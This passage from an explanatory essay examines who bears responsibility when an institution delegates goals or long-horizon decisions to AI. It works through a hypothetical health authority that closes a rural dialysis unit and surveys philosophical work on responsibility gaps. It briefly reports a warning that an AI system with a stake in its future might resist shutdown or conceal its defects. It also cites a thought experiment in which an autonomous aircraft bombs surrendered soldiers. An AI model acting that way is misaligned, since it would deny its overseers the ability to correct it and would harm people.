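# Delegating goals and long-term decisions to AI systems: where responsibility goes

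## What is handed over, and what responsibility means

Delegating to an AI system means letting it make choices that people in an organisation would otherwise make. In the simplest arrangements, the organisation sets the aim and the system does one narrow job, such as ranking loan applications. AI agents, which plan and act through software tools over many steps, let an organisation hand over more. It can grant long-horizon decision authority, which is standing permission to make many linked decisions over a long period without approval for each one. It can also hand over goal definition, which is the choice of what to aim at and how to trade one aim against another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats either step as more than dividing up work, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, and somebody then has to account for the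 outcome.

People disagree about who is responsible when an institution delegates goals or long-term decisions to an AI system. In one view, responsibility still exists but moves away from the institution. It ends up with the developer that trained the system, an overseer who never really decided anything, or nobody who can explain the decision.

### One health authority, three levels of delegation

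Suppose a regional health authority spends 100 million a year. Its board is the principal, the body that delegates and has the right to set or revise the goal. The authority is the deployer because it uses the AI system, and an outside company is the developer.

At level A the system schedules operations under fixed rules. Urgent cases go first, then the longest waits, and no theatre runs past eight in the evening. The board wrote the rules and still decides everything else, including which units stay open.

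At level B the board tells the system to cut avoidable deaths over five years and lets it pick the programmes. The system can expand stroke care, end a screening contract or move nurses without anyone approving each step. The board can withdraw the mandate.

At level C, the system decides what the authority should aim for over ten years and moves money accordingly. It might aim to reduce avoidable deaths, increase years of healthy life, or narrow the gap between rich and poor districts. The board still sets the size of the budget, chooses the system and, on paper, can end the arrangement.

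In year four a rural dialysis unit closes. It cost 2 million a year and treated 40 people, most of them three times a week. The nearest alternative is 70 minutes away by road. Within a year nine of the 40 have died, several after missing or giving up treatment. At level A the board itself voted to close the unit to save money. At level B the system closed it because spending the same 2 million on treating high blood pressure would prevent more deaths. At level C the system closed it because it had earlier chosen years of healthy life as the goal, and a unit full of old and very ill people scores badly on that measure.

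Goal definition and long-horizon authority both increase from level A to level C, but they can be handed over separately. The board could ask a system to choose the region's health aims in a single afternoon and then leave every later spending decision to the board's own managers. That would hand over goal definition with hardly any long-horizon authority, and level B does the opposite. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme for matching oversight to tasks that grades the length and irreversibility of a chain of actions separately from how contested its goal is. Long open-ended work, such as automated operations, gets a high grade for the chain and a medium one for contested goals, while setting policy goals gets the reverse. These grades are illustrative judgements, not measurements. Li and colleagues want the principal to keep authority over goal-setting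 and use AI for analysis and advice, which would rule out level C.

Economists drew a similar line for central banks. Debelle and Fischer's 1994 paper *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* distinguished goal independence from instrument independence. Goal independence lets a bank set the final aims of monetary policy, so it could decide that stable output matters more than stable prices. Instrument independence lets it choose the means. A bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate has neither, much like the scheduler at level A. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose contract with the government spelled out its goals, chose only its methods, as the system does at level B. Debelle and Fischer argued against leaving the trade-off between inflation and output to the bank, because others can hold it accountable only for clearly specified goals. Debelle repeated the advice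 in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, a 2017 Reserve Bank of Australia speech.

Debelle and Fischer also discuss the economist Kenneth Rogoff's proposal that a government steer policy by appointing a central banker whose dislike of inflation it already knows. A board at level C does something similar if it picks a system whose trained-in priorities it understands. If it does not understand them, the system's developer may have shaped the region's health policy without anyone intending it.

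In practice, aims and means are hard to separate. "Avoidable deaths" leaves open whether a death at 85 counts as much as a death at 40, and whether gains in the city may come at the expense of the villages. If the board has not settled such questions, the system settles them when it picks programmes, so delegating the means also delegates part of defining the goal. A manager's signature doesn't prove much about who made the decision, either. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, or effective control, while managers keep the formal right to decide.

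### Five senses of responsibility

Much of the confusion about AI and responsibility comes from switching between meanings of the word. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish causal responsibility, the responsibilities of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. It then divides moral responsibility roughly into answerability and blame. The dialysis unit case looks different under each of these five meanings.

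An actor is causally responsible for an outcome if it was one of the causes, even if it was not the only or main one. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the outcome. For one of the dead patients, the set might be a weak heart, an icy road, no hospital transport and the closed unit. The closure would then be a cause, because the other three conditions would not have been enough without it.

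Nobody can assume that the closure caused all nine deaths, since some people on dialysis would have died anyway. *Factors influencing dialysis withdrawal*, a review, cites one study in which patients who travelled more than 60 minutes had a higher risk of stopping treatment than those who travelled 15 minutes or less. However, *Changes in surgical quality and access after rural hospital closures*, which used American insurance claims from 2010 to 2020, found no significant evidence of more deaths or complications among surgical patients whose nearest hospital had closed. But their median journey grew only from 13.1 to 16.4 miles, and surgical patients travel for treatment far less often than dialysis patients, who typically go three times a week. An investigator would have to examine each death separately. The closure itself has several causes at levels B and C, including the system's calculation,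 the board's mandate and the developer's training choices. Delegation adds causes, but the board remains one of them.

Being to blame for something takes more than causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person clearly caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. On Porter and colleagues' account, a blameworthy person was a cause, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. At level A the board members may well meet every condition, since they voted on this unit and could look up the distances. At level B they voted, four years earlier, for fewer deaths. Perhaps they should have foreseen that a system instructed to count deaths would close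 small and costly units, but that probably depends on what anyone had told them about such systems. At level C they did not even choose the measure on which the unit did badly. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone seems to deserve blame but nobody meets the usual conditions.

A person is answerable for a decision when others may properly ask for the reasons behind it and the person owes them a reply. A good reply can end the matter. In *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility*, Duff (2024) describes the criminal trial this way: defendants answer to a charge, and face conviction and punishment unless they give an exculpatory answer. Duff adds that people answer *to* a person or body with the authority to call them to account.

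The chief executive of the health authority might answer to a minister, or to the bereaved families, by showing that the 2 million prevented more deaths elsewhere. At level A that could be a complete answer. At level B the chief executive can explain why the board delegated the decision, but not why this unit closed and another stayed open. In *Between Hammer and Terminator*, Sileno and Zurek (2023) observe that different agents can determine an action, justify it and take the blame for it. This often happens in an ordinary hospital, but there the person justifying the action can usually ask the person who determined it. At level B the chief executive has a system's calculations to consult instead.

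Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. In a common-law country the families might sue for negligence, and would have to show that the defendant owed the patients a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that the law can also hold a party vicariously responsible for a harm it did nothing to cause; the standard case is an employer who pays for an employee's wrong. The health authority is a legal person with a budget, and the families can easily find it at every level, but it could compensate them in full without anyone telling them why the unit closed.

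Forward-looking duty is what someone must do from now on because of their role. Somebody has to arrange transport for the 31 surviving patients, and before the closure somebody had a duty to check the travel times. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but not duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. The duty to check therefore belongs to a person or an institution even if the system did the checking. They add that a duty should be clear, achievable and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. If the board asks a manager to review 300 budget changes a week on top of other work, the manager has a duty in name only. *What's my role?* records other ways duties fail: nobody assigns them, two parties hold the same one, or nobody tells the holder. At level B, the check on travel times could easily go unassigned because the finance office believes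 the system covers it and the developer believes the finance office does.

### Accountability as an arrangement

Accountability is the arrangement that makes people give the reasons they owe, which they might otherwise never have to do. The Dutch public administration scholar Bovens defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a professional tribunal. Consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation, and on Bovens's view it is enough that the actor could face them, even if the forum imposes none.

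This narrow definition is useful because it separates accountability from transparency and control. If the health authority published every transfer of money the system made, the transfers would be transparent, but there would be no accountability until a forum questioned someone about them. The board's power to switch the system off is a form of control, not accountability, because the board can use it without anyone explaining anything.

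The difficulty of finding the right person to question was already familiar in the European Union, the subject of Bovens's writing. Policies pass through so many officials that an organisation's conduct often comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Forums cope by calling to account the organisation as a whole, its head, all its members, or each official in proportion to that official's contribution. Bovens considers the proportionate approach by far the most morally adequate. Level B damages this approach most, because no individual official made the contribution that mattered, the choice of this unit. Still, a closure by an AI system should be compared with a closure by a real bureaucracy, which has orphaned decisions of its own, rather than by an ideal manager who remembers everything.

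### The displacement claim and its rivals

Given these distinctions, the displacement claim is that when an institution gives an AI system the authority to define goals or make long-term decisions, at least one kind of responsibility for the resulting decisions shifts away from the people who would have held it had they decided themselves. It moves to developers, to overseers who lacked the time, knowledge or power to decide otherwise, or to someone who owes an explanation that nobody can give. In the last case, someone is still responsible. The chair of the health authority still has to appear before the inquiry and still owes the families a reply, but has none to give.

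DeBardeleben (2026) gives a recent version of the argument in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. A scientist tempted to hide a failed check knows that doing so could damage their career, and feels that pressure before deciding. An AI system has no career, and the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it, so accountability is "displaced outward". DeBardeleben distinguishes this from alignment, the effort to make a system behave as people intend, and from liability, which gives companies a reason to be careful but affects the system only through their choices. The argument establishes that the burden shifts from the one who acts to the people nearby, but not which of those people end up with it, and the wider claim depends on that.

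One rival view is that responsibility vanishes, so nobody is to blame for the nine deaths or has to answer for them. Porter and colleagues reject this quickly, arguing that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless it can "simply evaporate". This refutation is weak, because anyone who believes in responsibility gaps will reply that blame sometimes does evaporate.

Others think responsibility stays where it was. Sileno and Zurek "firmly believe that humans are ultimately responsible". If this refers to humans in general, it is compatible with displacement, since overseers and developers are human too. It conflicts with the displacement claim only if it means that the board members who delegated at level B are as blameworthy and as answerable for the closure as if they had voted for it.

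Responsibility might also pass to the machine. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues for ways that third parties and the state could hold an AI system itself accountable, or an entity associated with it, such as an owner. Its example is a system that people trust to adjudicate some type of dispute and that keeps working after its owner has gone. The dialysis case offers less support for this view, because the families have an authority they can sue. DeBardeleben also warns that a system with enough of a stake in its own future to fear sanctions might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. Porter and colleagues suspect that talk of transferring duties to machines helps people avoid their own.

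Each of these positions could be right about only some senses of "responsibility". For example, liability for the closure could stay with the authority while answerability moves to an overseer and, at level C, no one is to blame.

### Five conditions of governance

Whether governance remains possible is a separate matter from who deserves blame. Governance here means that people can hold a decision-maker to account and change its course. Five conditions serve as a working yardstick:

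1. People can identify someone to ask. The families know whose decision the closure was, or at least who must speak for it.
2. That person knows enough to answer. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) holds that accountability requires understanding suited to the responsibility, along with access to the evidence, authority to decide and a chance to respond.
3. Those whom the decision affects can contest it, before a body that has to listen.
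4. Someone can change the decision. Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend decisions among the possible consequences of a bad account.
5. Consequences follow. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* places them at the end of a sequence that starts with giving reasons and passes through debate and judgement.

The list draws on Bovens but is more demanding. His definition would count a relationship as accountability even if the official who appeared understood little of what had happened, or if it was too late to change anything. The official's understanding and the timing both matter in the dialysis case. At level B, the families can easily find the chief executive, but it is unclear what the chief executive knows. The closure may also quickly become hard to reverse, because once the nurses have found other jobs and the authority has sold the building, reopening the unit is a new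 project. At level C, the decision is also harder to contest. The families can object to the closure, but their main objection is to the aim that made it look sensible, and they have nowhere to take that objection unless the board has set up a body to hear objections to aims.

Each kind of evidence covers only part of this subject. Philosophical argument can show which conditions blame requires and whether they can all fail at once, but not how often they do. Formal models can show when an overseer has reason to check and when the overseer is better off approving without checking, given assumptions about costs and information. Experiments measure whom people blame, not who deserves it, and how delegating changes people's conduct. Trials of AI agents provide evidence on whether a system keeps to its goal over a long task and whether anyone could notice if it did not. Court rulings and public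 inquiries record who paid and who had to explain, so they are the most direct evidence on liability and answerability. Evidence on whether an institution can take back authority after years of delegating it comes mainly from historical analogies and conjectural scenarios.

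## Philosophical arguments on whether anyone remains responsible

The argument that nobody is to blame for what a learning machine does goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias begins with ordinary objects, for which whoever has control is responsible. Someone who lights a candle and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody has control, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for that accident, and society bears the loss.

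Machines that keep learning while in use would make such cases common. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, at great expense. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have predicted this wait, and the system cannot learn without making some mistakes. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

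1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns in use behaves in ways that its makers and users can neither predict in detail nor control.
3. So its makers and users are not to blame for that behaviour.
4. The machine is not to blame either.
5. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias barely defends his claim that the machine is not to blame, and he mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Treating them together makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because a court can order a company to pay even if the company is blameless.

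The claim about control also fits a lift better than a health authority. A lift has to respond in seconds, whereas closing a dialysis unit takes months, and the board could ask for a list of planned closures at any time. Matthias considers supervision impossible when the machine has more information than its operator, when it works too fast, or when a human supervisor would cost too much. The cost argument is weaker than the other two. A board that gives one manager 300 budget changes a week to review is saving money on supervision, so it has partly caused its own ignorance.

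### Whether a machine can be to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues for the step that Matthias left unsupported. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the system's limits, or if it has learned enough to make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Sparrow also thinks it unfair to blame the commanding officer, though the officer seems a better candidate than the programmers. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts responsibility for shells that land off target, but a shell does not choose its target as the aircraft did.

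The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow holds that blaming someone means treating them as fit for punishment, and that punishment must make them suffer. An army could dock a machine's wages or destroy it, but this would not be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that called for sympathy. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear the guilt. A just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

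The suffering test is doubtful, because people blame the dead, whom nobody can punish. Better reasons to doubt that a machine can be responsible concern what it can understand and intend. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most philosophers deny that AI systems can bear responsibility, because they lack freedom, higher-level intentions and the ability to act for reasons. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), adds that a program can get excellent results without anything like beliefs or intentions, and that even one with a humanlike mind might be insensitive to moral reasons. These claims depend on what AI systems are like, so they could be false of a future system. But Sparrow points out that a machine capable of deserving punishment would also have moral claims on people. For example, a health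 board that could properly blame its system for the deaths could not simply delete it when the contract ended.

Sparrow also holds that when an agent acts on its own ends, nobody else is responsible for what it does. This matters at level C, where the system chose years of healthy life as the goal. But Sparrow's claim is false as a general rule. Someone who hires a killer is guilty of murder even though the killer acts freely. The board cannot escape blame just because the system chose the goal.

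### The retribution gap

Danaher's main argument is that people harmed by machines will often want someone punished when no one deserves it. People who suffer harm look for a culprit, and Danaher cites psychological research suggesting that they punish according to desert more than deterrence. As machines act more independently, they will cause more of the harm, but often neither they nor their makers will deserve punishment. Danaher thinks that deserving it requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, not just an ordinary lapse. Insurance could compensate the victims but would not give them a culprit to punish.

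Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution need not see any gap here, because no guilty person escapes. The danger is that people will punish somebody anyway. In the dialysis case, they could easily shift the blame to the manager who signed the closure while overseeing 300 budget changes a week, even though the manager did not deserve it.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, argues that people should resist the urge for retribution. Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps arise where AI systems are used, though not because of AI itself, and doubts that practices of blame are worth protecting, citing evidence that they do harm. Gogoshin also cites the philosopher Peter Königs's reply to Danaher that sanctions aimed at preventing future harm could satisfy the public's desire for justice. Such sanctions may calm public anger, but they would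 not explain to the families why the unit closed.

### Gaps in more than blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They describe four gaps:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own conduct to one another, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. This is a failure of answerability.
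- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because the real discretion has passed to programmers at a private contractor.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duties, or lack the skill or motivation to carry them out.

The dialysis case can involve any of these gaps without the others. At level B, the board might deserve blame for delegating carelessly but still be able to tell the families exactly why this unit closed, if the system kept good records. The board might also be blameless but unable to explain the closure because the records were useless. If nobody had the job of checking travel times, there would have been an active responsibility gap before anyone died. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that companies and bureaucracies produce gaps without AI.

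In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Da Silva (2024) objects that grouping these problems together causes confusion, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Da Silva reserves the term "responsibility gap" for a mismatch between how much responsibility people can bear under the leading theories and how much we strongly intuit that someone should bear. A gap can therefore exist even if someone is to blame. The board might deserve some blame, but far less than seems fitting given the deaths.

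### Tracing blame back to the decision to delegate

People blame a drunk driver for getting drunk before driving, even if the driver had little control at the moment of the crash. Matthias's argument is open to the same reply, because the control that matters came earlier. The board freely chose to let a system make decisions such as closing the dialysis unit, even though it did not choose the closure itself. According to MacIntosh (2017), deputising agents whom nobody directly controls is already well understood in morality and law. Robots add little that is philosophically new, apart from the question of how much people can responsibly entrust to them at a given stage of the technology.

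Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the examples of a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system that then kills civilians, and a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. In their view, both deserve blame because they "could and should have known better". Blaming developers is more controversial, since they have less power over the decision to deploy. Matthias also allows for some tracing of responsibility, conceding in a note that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings.

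Tracing works well at level B, because people can be to blame for a harm without foreseeing its details. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even without knowing which child would step into the road. If the developer had warned the board that a system told to cut deaths tends to close small and costly services, and the board set no limit on travel times, then the board accepted the kind of harm that followed. The blame also doesn't depend entirely on a vote four years earlier. The board could have withdrawn the mandate in any year, so it failed again each time it renewed the arrangement without looking at the results.

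Tracing is weaker at level C because the board foresaw that the system would choose a goal, but not which one. If the system had chosen to narrow the gap between rich and poor districts, a remote dialysis unit might have survived or even grown. The board could be sure only that some patients would lose out, which is true of every health budget, including those that boards write themselves. To trace the deaths to the board, a critic would have to show that the board had reason to expect a goal that would disadvantage old and very ill people. Published tests in which the system favoured such goals would be enough to show this.

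A critic might say instead that the board was reckless to hand over the choice of goal without knowing what would come of it. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so the charge depends on how large the risk was and what the board stood to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that the closure caused five of the nine deaths, and that a sensible board would have put the chance of such a closure at one in 20. The board then risked a quarter of a death on average. If it had good evidence that the system would prevent 30 deaths elsewhere, many people would call the risk justified. An awkward consequence is that the better AI systems perform on average, the harder it is to blame anyone for relying on one that goes wrong. But averages leave out who bears the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to simple utilitarian reasoning about AI because it neglects individual rights and fairness,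 and a board that knowingly put all of the risk on one group of patients would be more blameworthy.

Even a reckless board might not deserve blame in proportion to the deaths. A second health authority could delegate on the same terms with the same information, and its system could happen to choose a goal that spares the dialysis unit. If blame depends on the risk people take, both boards deserve the same blame for careless delegation, which is much less than the blame for killing people. But many people judge a drunk driver who kills someone more harshly than one who gets home safely. Philosophers have not settled whether luck should affect blame in this way, a question they call the problem of moral luck. Danaher thinks the link between a machine's makers and the harm it causes can become so weak that they deserve less blame than the gravity of the harm would call for, and that large teams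 divide that blame further. Danaher also rejects solving this by calling it reckless to build any highly autonomous machine, since people do not treat the makers of other useful devices that way.

### Where the system's goals come from

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa offers another way to connect the harm to people. An AI system may work out how to pursue a goal and may set itself smaller goals, but its overall goal comes from the people who designed and approved it. Popa's example is an app that monitors mental health and, when the evidence is unclear, overestimates the user's risk of self-harm. Explaining this behaviour requires knowing that the designers wanted users to seek help, as well as how the software works. To decide who is responsible, Popa looks at the human goals behind a system and at the other norms it should not undermine.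 A robot toy that runs around to entertain a child and then knocks the child over has served its goal but broken a safety norm that its designers should have taken into account.

Level B fits this analysis. The board's goal was to cut avoidable deaths, closing the unit was a sub-goal, and somebody should have built in a rule against leaving very ill patients without treatment nearby. But Popa agrees with Matthias that people should not be blamed for what they could not fully control. When the app wrongly concludes that a patient has recovered, Popa's remedy is better programming or training. The argument therefore supports a duty to explain and repair, but does not settle whether anyone is to blame.

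At level C, Popa could say that even years of healthy life is a sub-goal serving the board's broader aim of running a good health service. But that aim fits all three goals the system might have chosen, so it cannot explain why the system chose this one. The choice probably came from the system's training, through which the developer may have influenced it unintentionally. People's goals owe a great deal to their upbringing, but that does not make their parents responsible for everything they do. Popa also relies on a 2019 review by Ezenkwu and Starkey, which found that most approaches of the time did not let systems identify their own goals, but this is poor evidence about AI agents in 2026.

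### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

Some philosophers deny that there is much of a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, whose work Da Silva summarises, argues that where blame seems to be missing, other practices such as giving reasons can sometimes address the problem. Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage", arguing that AI systems are not independent enough to do harm on their own and that the harm comes from reckless or malicious developers or users. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that gaps exist but do not think they are new. They argue that people accept that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions, and can accept the same for AI if the risk to each person is as low as technology allows.

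Tigard's reply depends on somebody knowing the reasons for the decision. If the system kept a usable record of the options it compared, the chief executive could give the families a real answer, perhaps even at level C.

Königs is surely right about many cases. A board that let an AI system choose the region's health goals without asking what goals it had chosen elsewhere would be reckless. But a board could run trials, take outside advice and set limits, and still get a goal nobody expected. Königs must either call that board reckless too, which seems unfair, or admit there is a responsibility gap.

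Simpson and Müller can say that the careful board did enough. But while engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that whether such standards are possible for AI is disputed. They also worry about letting technical experts decide, because experts may sincerely believe they did all that anyone could expect when the public would disagree. At level C, "enough" is hard to define because there is no established practice of handing a region's health aims to a machine.

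### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Even if the careful board is not to blame, its chair would be wrong to shrug off the deaths. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own, and observed that people expect the driver to feel more than a bystander's regret. Trystan Goetze similarly argues that people who build autonomous systems have a moral tie to what those systems do, called moral entanglement, and ought to take responsibility for the harm even when they are not to blame for it. In the dialysis case, taking responsibility could mean apologising, explaining as much as possible, arranging transport and trying to reopen the unit.

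Moral entanglement works about as well at level C as at level B, since it does not require anyone to have foreseen the goal. But it probably applies to the developer's engineers, the board and the manager who signed the closure, and it does not by itself determine which of them should apologise and which should pay.

Maximilian Kiener proposes that people can take responsibility at will. As Da Silva describes it, someone steps forward after the event and accepts the consequences that a fully responsible person would have faced. Kiener prefers this to relying on a person's role, because a job title cannot make a blameless chief executive blameworthy, and if the executive is to blame, there was never a responsibility gap. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance, which they call "blank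 check" responsibility.

Volunteering to take responsibility has limits. The philosopher David Enoch, on whose work Kiener draws, denies that anyone can choose to accept blame. A mother who confesses to her son's crime may go to prison for it, but this does not make her guilty. Signing in advance is also open to abuse, since a health authority could pay a respected figure to accept responsibility and then resign when something goes wrong. At level C that person would not know which aims they were vouching for. The families would know who had accepted responsibility and would see that person resign, but they would still have no explanation.

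### Blaming the organisation

Philip Pettit holds that organisations themselves can be responsible. His example is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found the ferry company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. Pettit argues that the only way to guard against such gaps in responsibility is to hold the company itself responsible.

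A group can also reach a decision that none of its members supports. Da Silva repeats Pettit's example of a three-member committee that must decide whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. Under its rules, the cut goes ahead only if a majority votes yes on each of three issues. Each member votes no on a different issue and yes on the other two, so each would reject the pay cut. But every issue passes by two votes to one, and the cut goes ahead. The employees cannot properly blame any one member, although the committee made the decision.

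Blaming the organisation is probably the most convincing reply at level B. The health authority outlasts its board members, keeps records, and can apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures. The AI system is part of how it makes decisions, much like its finance department, so the closure was the authority's own decision. Level C is more difficult. The authority can still pay and apologise, but to recognise that the goal itself was wrong, it needs a way to judge goals without relying on the system. A board that still debates the region's health aims can do this, but one that has left such questions to the system for ten years may have lost the ability.

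Punishment is a problem at either level. A fine on a health authority takes money from patients' care. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis many people wanted individual bankers punished and did not think fining or dissolving the banks was enough.

Christian List, who developed the theory of group agency with Pettit, extends it to AI. He argues that an AI system that met the conditions for responsibility would be responsible in the way a company is. If a system cannot meet them, his second-best solution is to require someone else to accept strict liability, which means paying even when not at fault. The families would receive money, but the person who pays would not thereby be to blame.

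### Tragic choices

According to Da Silva's summary, Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are desirable. Some choices are tragic because even the right option harms people in a way that seems to call for a response. People can deny that such choices exist, make somebody bear the burden of choosing, or delegate the choice. Danaher thinks delegating to a machine is sometimes best because it spares people the anguish, which a machine does not feel, and can get them to do what they ought to do.

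The dialysis case suits this argument. If spending the 2 million on treating high blood pressure would prevent more deaths, then closing the unit may be right, but board members who know the patients might not be able to bring themselves to do it. Under Danaher's proposal, the system makes the choice, so nobody has to live with having made it.

However, the board gets the relief while the families suffer the consequences. Sparrow argues that the relatives of people killed in war are owed an answer about who was responsible and what the reasons were, and the relatives of dialysis patients seem to be owed no less. The anguish may also be useful, because a board member who dreads facing 40 patients has a reason to arrange transport before the unit closes. Da Silva adds that a responsibility gap that does little harm in itself becomes serious if it leaves many people without compensation for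 severe losses.

The argument works best when everyone agrees on what should happen but nobody wants to do it. At level C, people disagree about the aim, and some would put fairness to remote districts ahead of years of healthy life. A machine can spare them the discomfort of debating this, but it cannot show that either side was wrong.

### Sharing responsibility before anything goes wrong

Most of these arguments are about whom to blame after a harm. Buddeberg starts earlier and treats responsibility as a practice of giving reasons to the people an action affects. Buddeberg adopts the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that everyone shares responsibility for finding problems, discussing them, and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. Buddeberg also adopts Iris Marion Young's idea that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, to a degree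 that depends on their position and power. Buddeberg keeps individual responsibility alongside shared responsibility.

Buddeberg also welcomes human overseers, but only if they know how the system works, understand the decision it proposes, weigh the moral and legal considerations, and have enough time to do so. If nobody understands how the system reached its result, the overseer can explain only why people used it. The chief executive is in that position at level B.

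Shared responsibility does little to help the families after the closure, because they cannot question an entire society. It is more useful at level C before the system has chosen a goal. If the public shares responsibility for examining the aims of its health service, then someone has to set up a forum to hear objections to those aims, and on Apel's view everyone has a duty to see that this happens. Whether a board may hand over such a choice at all is a separate question of legitimacy.

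### Where argument runs out

Philosophers can show by argument alone that responsibility gaps are possible. A system used by a careful board at level C could make a surprising choice for which neither the board nor the system meets the conditions for blame. They can also show that a board does not escape blame just by giving up control, since it may be to blame for giving it up. How often real institutions are in the careful board's position depends on facts that philosophers have mostly had to assume.

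The most important of these is whether anyone can predict what goals a system will choose. Matthias assumed that nobody could, because the machines would keep learning in use. But a developer can also stop training a system before releasing it, so the board can test the exact version it will use, though not in every situation the system will face. If these tests show which goals the system tends to choose, blame can be traced to the board even at level C. Otherwise, the board may have a real excuse.

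A board is at fault for skipping a check only if the check would have worked, so the case for blaming the board also depends on whether a reviewer with a realistic workload can catch a bad decision. The charge of recklessness and Danaher's defence of delegation both depend on whether the system's choices save more lives than the board's would. If people who leave the choice of aims to a system for years lose the ability to judge those aims, the health authority might become unable to recognise a mistake, even if it could still pay compensation for one.

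## Arguments about who may set goals and must justify them

The families could know who is to blame for the nine deaths and still ask why the region's health service put years of healthy life ahead of other aims, and what gave anyone the right to decide that. Both questions arise even if closing the dialysis unit was the best thing to do.

At level B the chief executive can defend the closure by pointing to the aim. The board asked for fewer avoidable deaths, the money prevented more deaths elsewhere, and a critic can check the sums. Defending the aim is harder, because the sums depend on it. Suppose the unit prevents five deaths a year and spending the same 2 million on high blood pressure would prevent eight. Patients saved by dialysis live another four years at 60 per cent of full health, and those saved by the blood pressure programme live another ten years at 90 per cent. The unit then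 produces 12 years of healthy life and the programme 72. But if the unit serves the poorest district and most of the blood pressure patients live in the city, keeping the unit does more to narrow the gap between rich and poor, so people who agree on all of these figures could still disagree about whether to close it.

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that values are plural and sometimes incommensurable, so some decisions can be better than others without any single one being best. For example, teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being the best career for them. If health aims are like careers, a more capable system could rule out the bad ones but could not find a single correct one, so someone would have to choose among the rest, and it would matter who did.

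Tasioulas thinks it can matter who decides even when there is a correct answer. Cancer patients want an accurate diagnosis and hardly care whether a person or a machine makes it. But when a robot judge sends a defendant to prison, the defendant seems to lose something even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's would have been, because citizens are supposed to answer to one another under the law. Setting a region's health aims involves both kinds of decision, since estimating how many deaths a programme prevents is like diagnosis, while deciding how much the old and very ill should count is more like sentencing.

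### Who owes reasons to whom

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what people who hold power over others use it for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to it. A good enough purpose can sometimes justify power by itself, but only when no less objectionable method would achieve something comparable. Using power properly means staying within limits, following public rules, treating like cases alike, and letting people challenge or replace whoever is in charge. Lazar thinks the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation and that competence is not enough.

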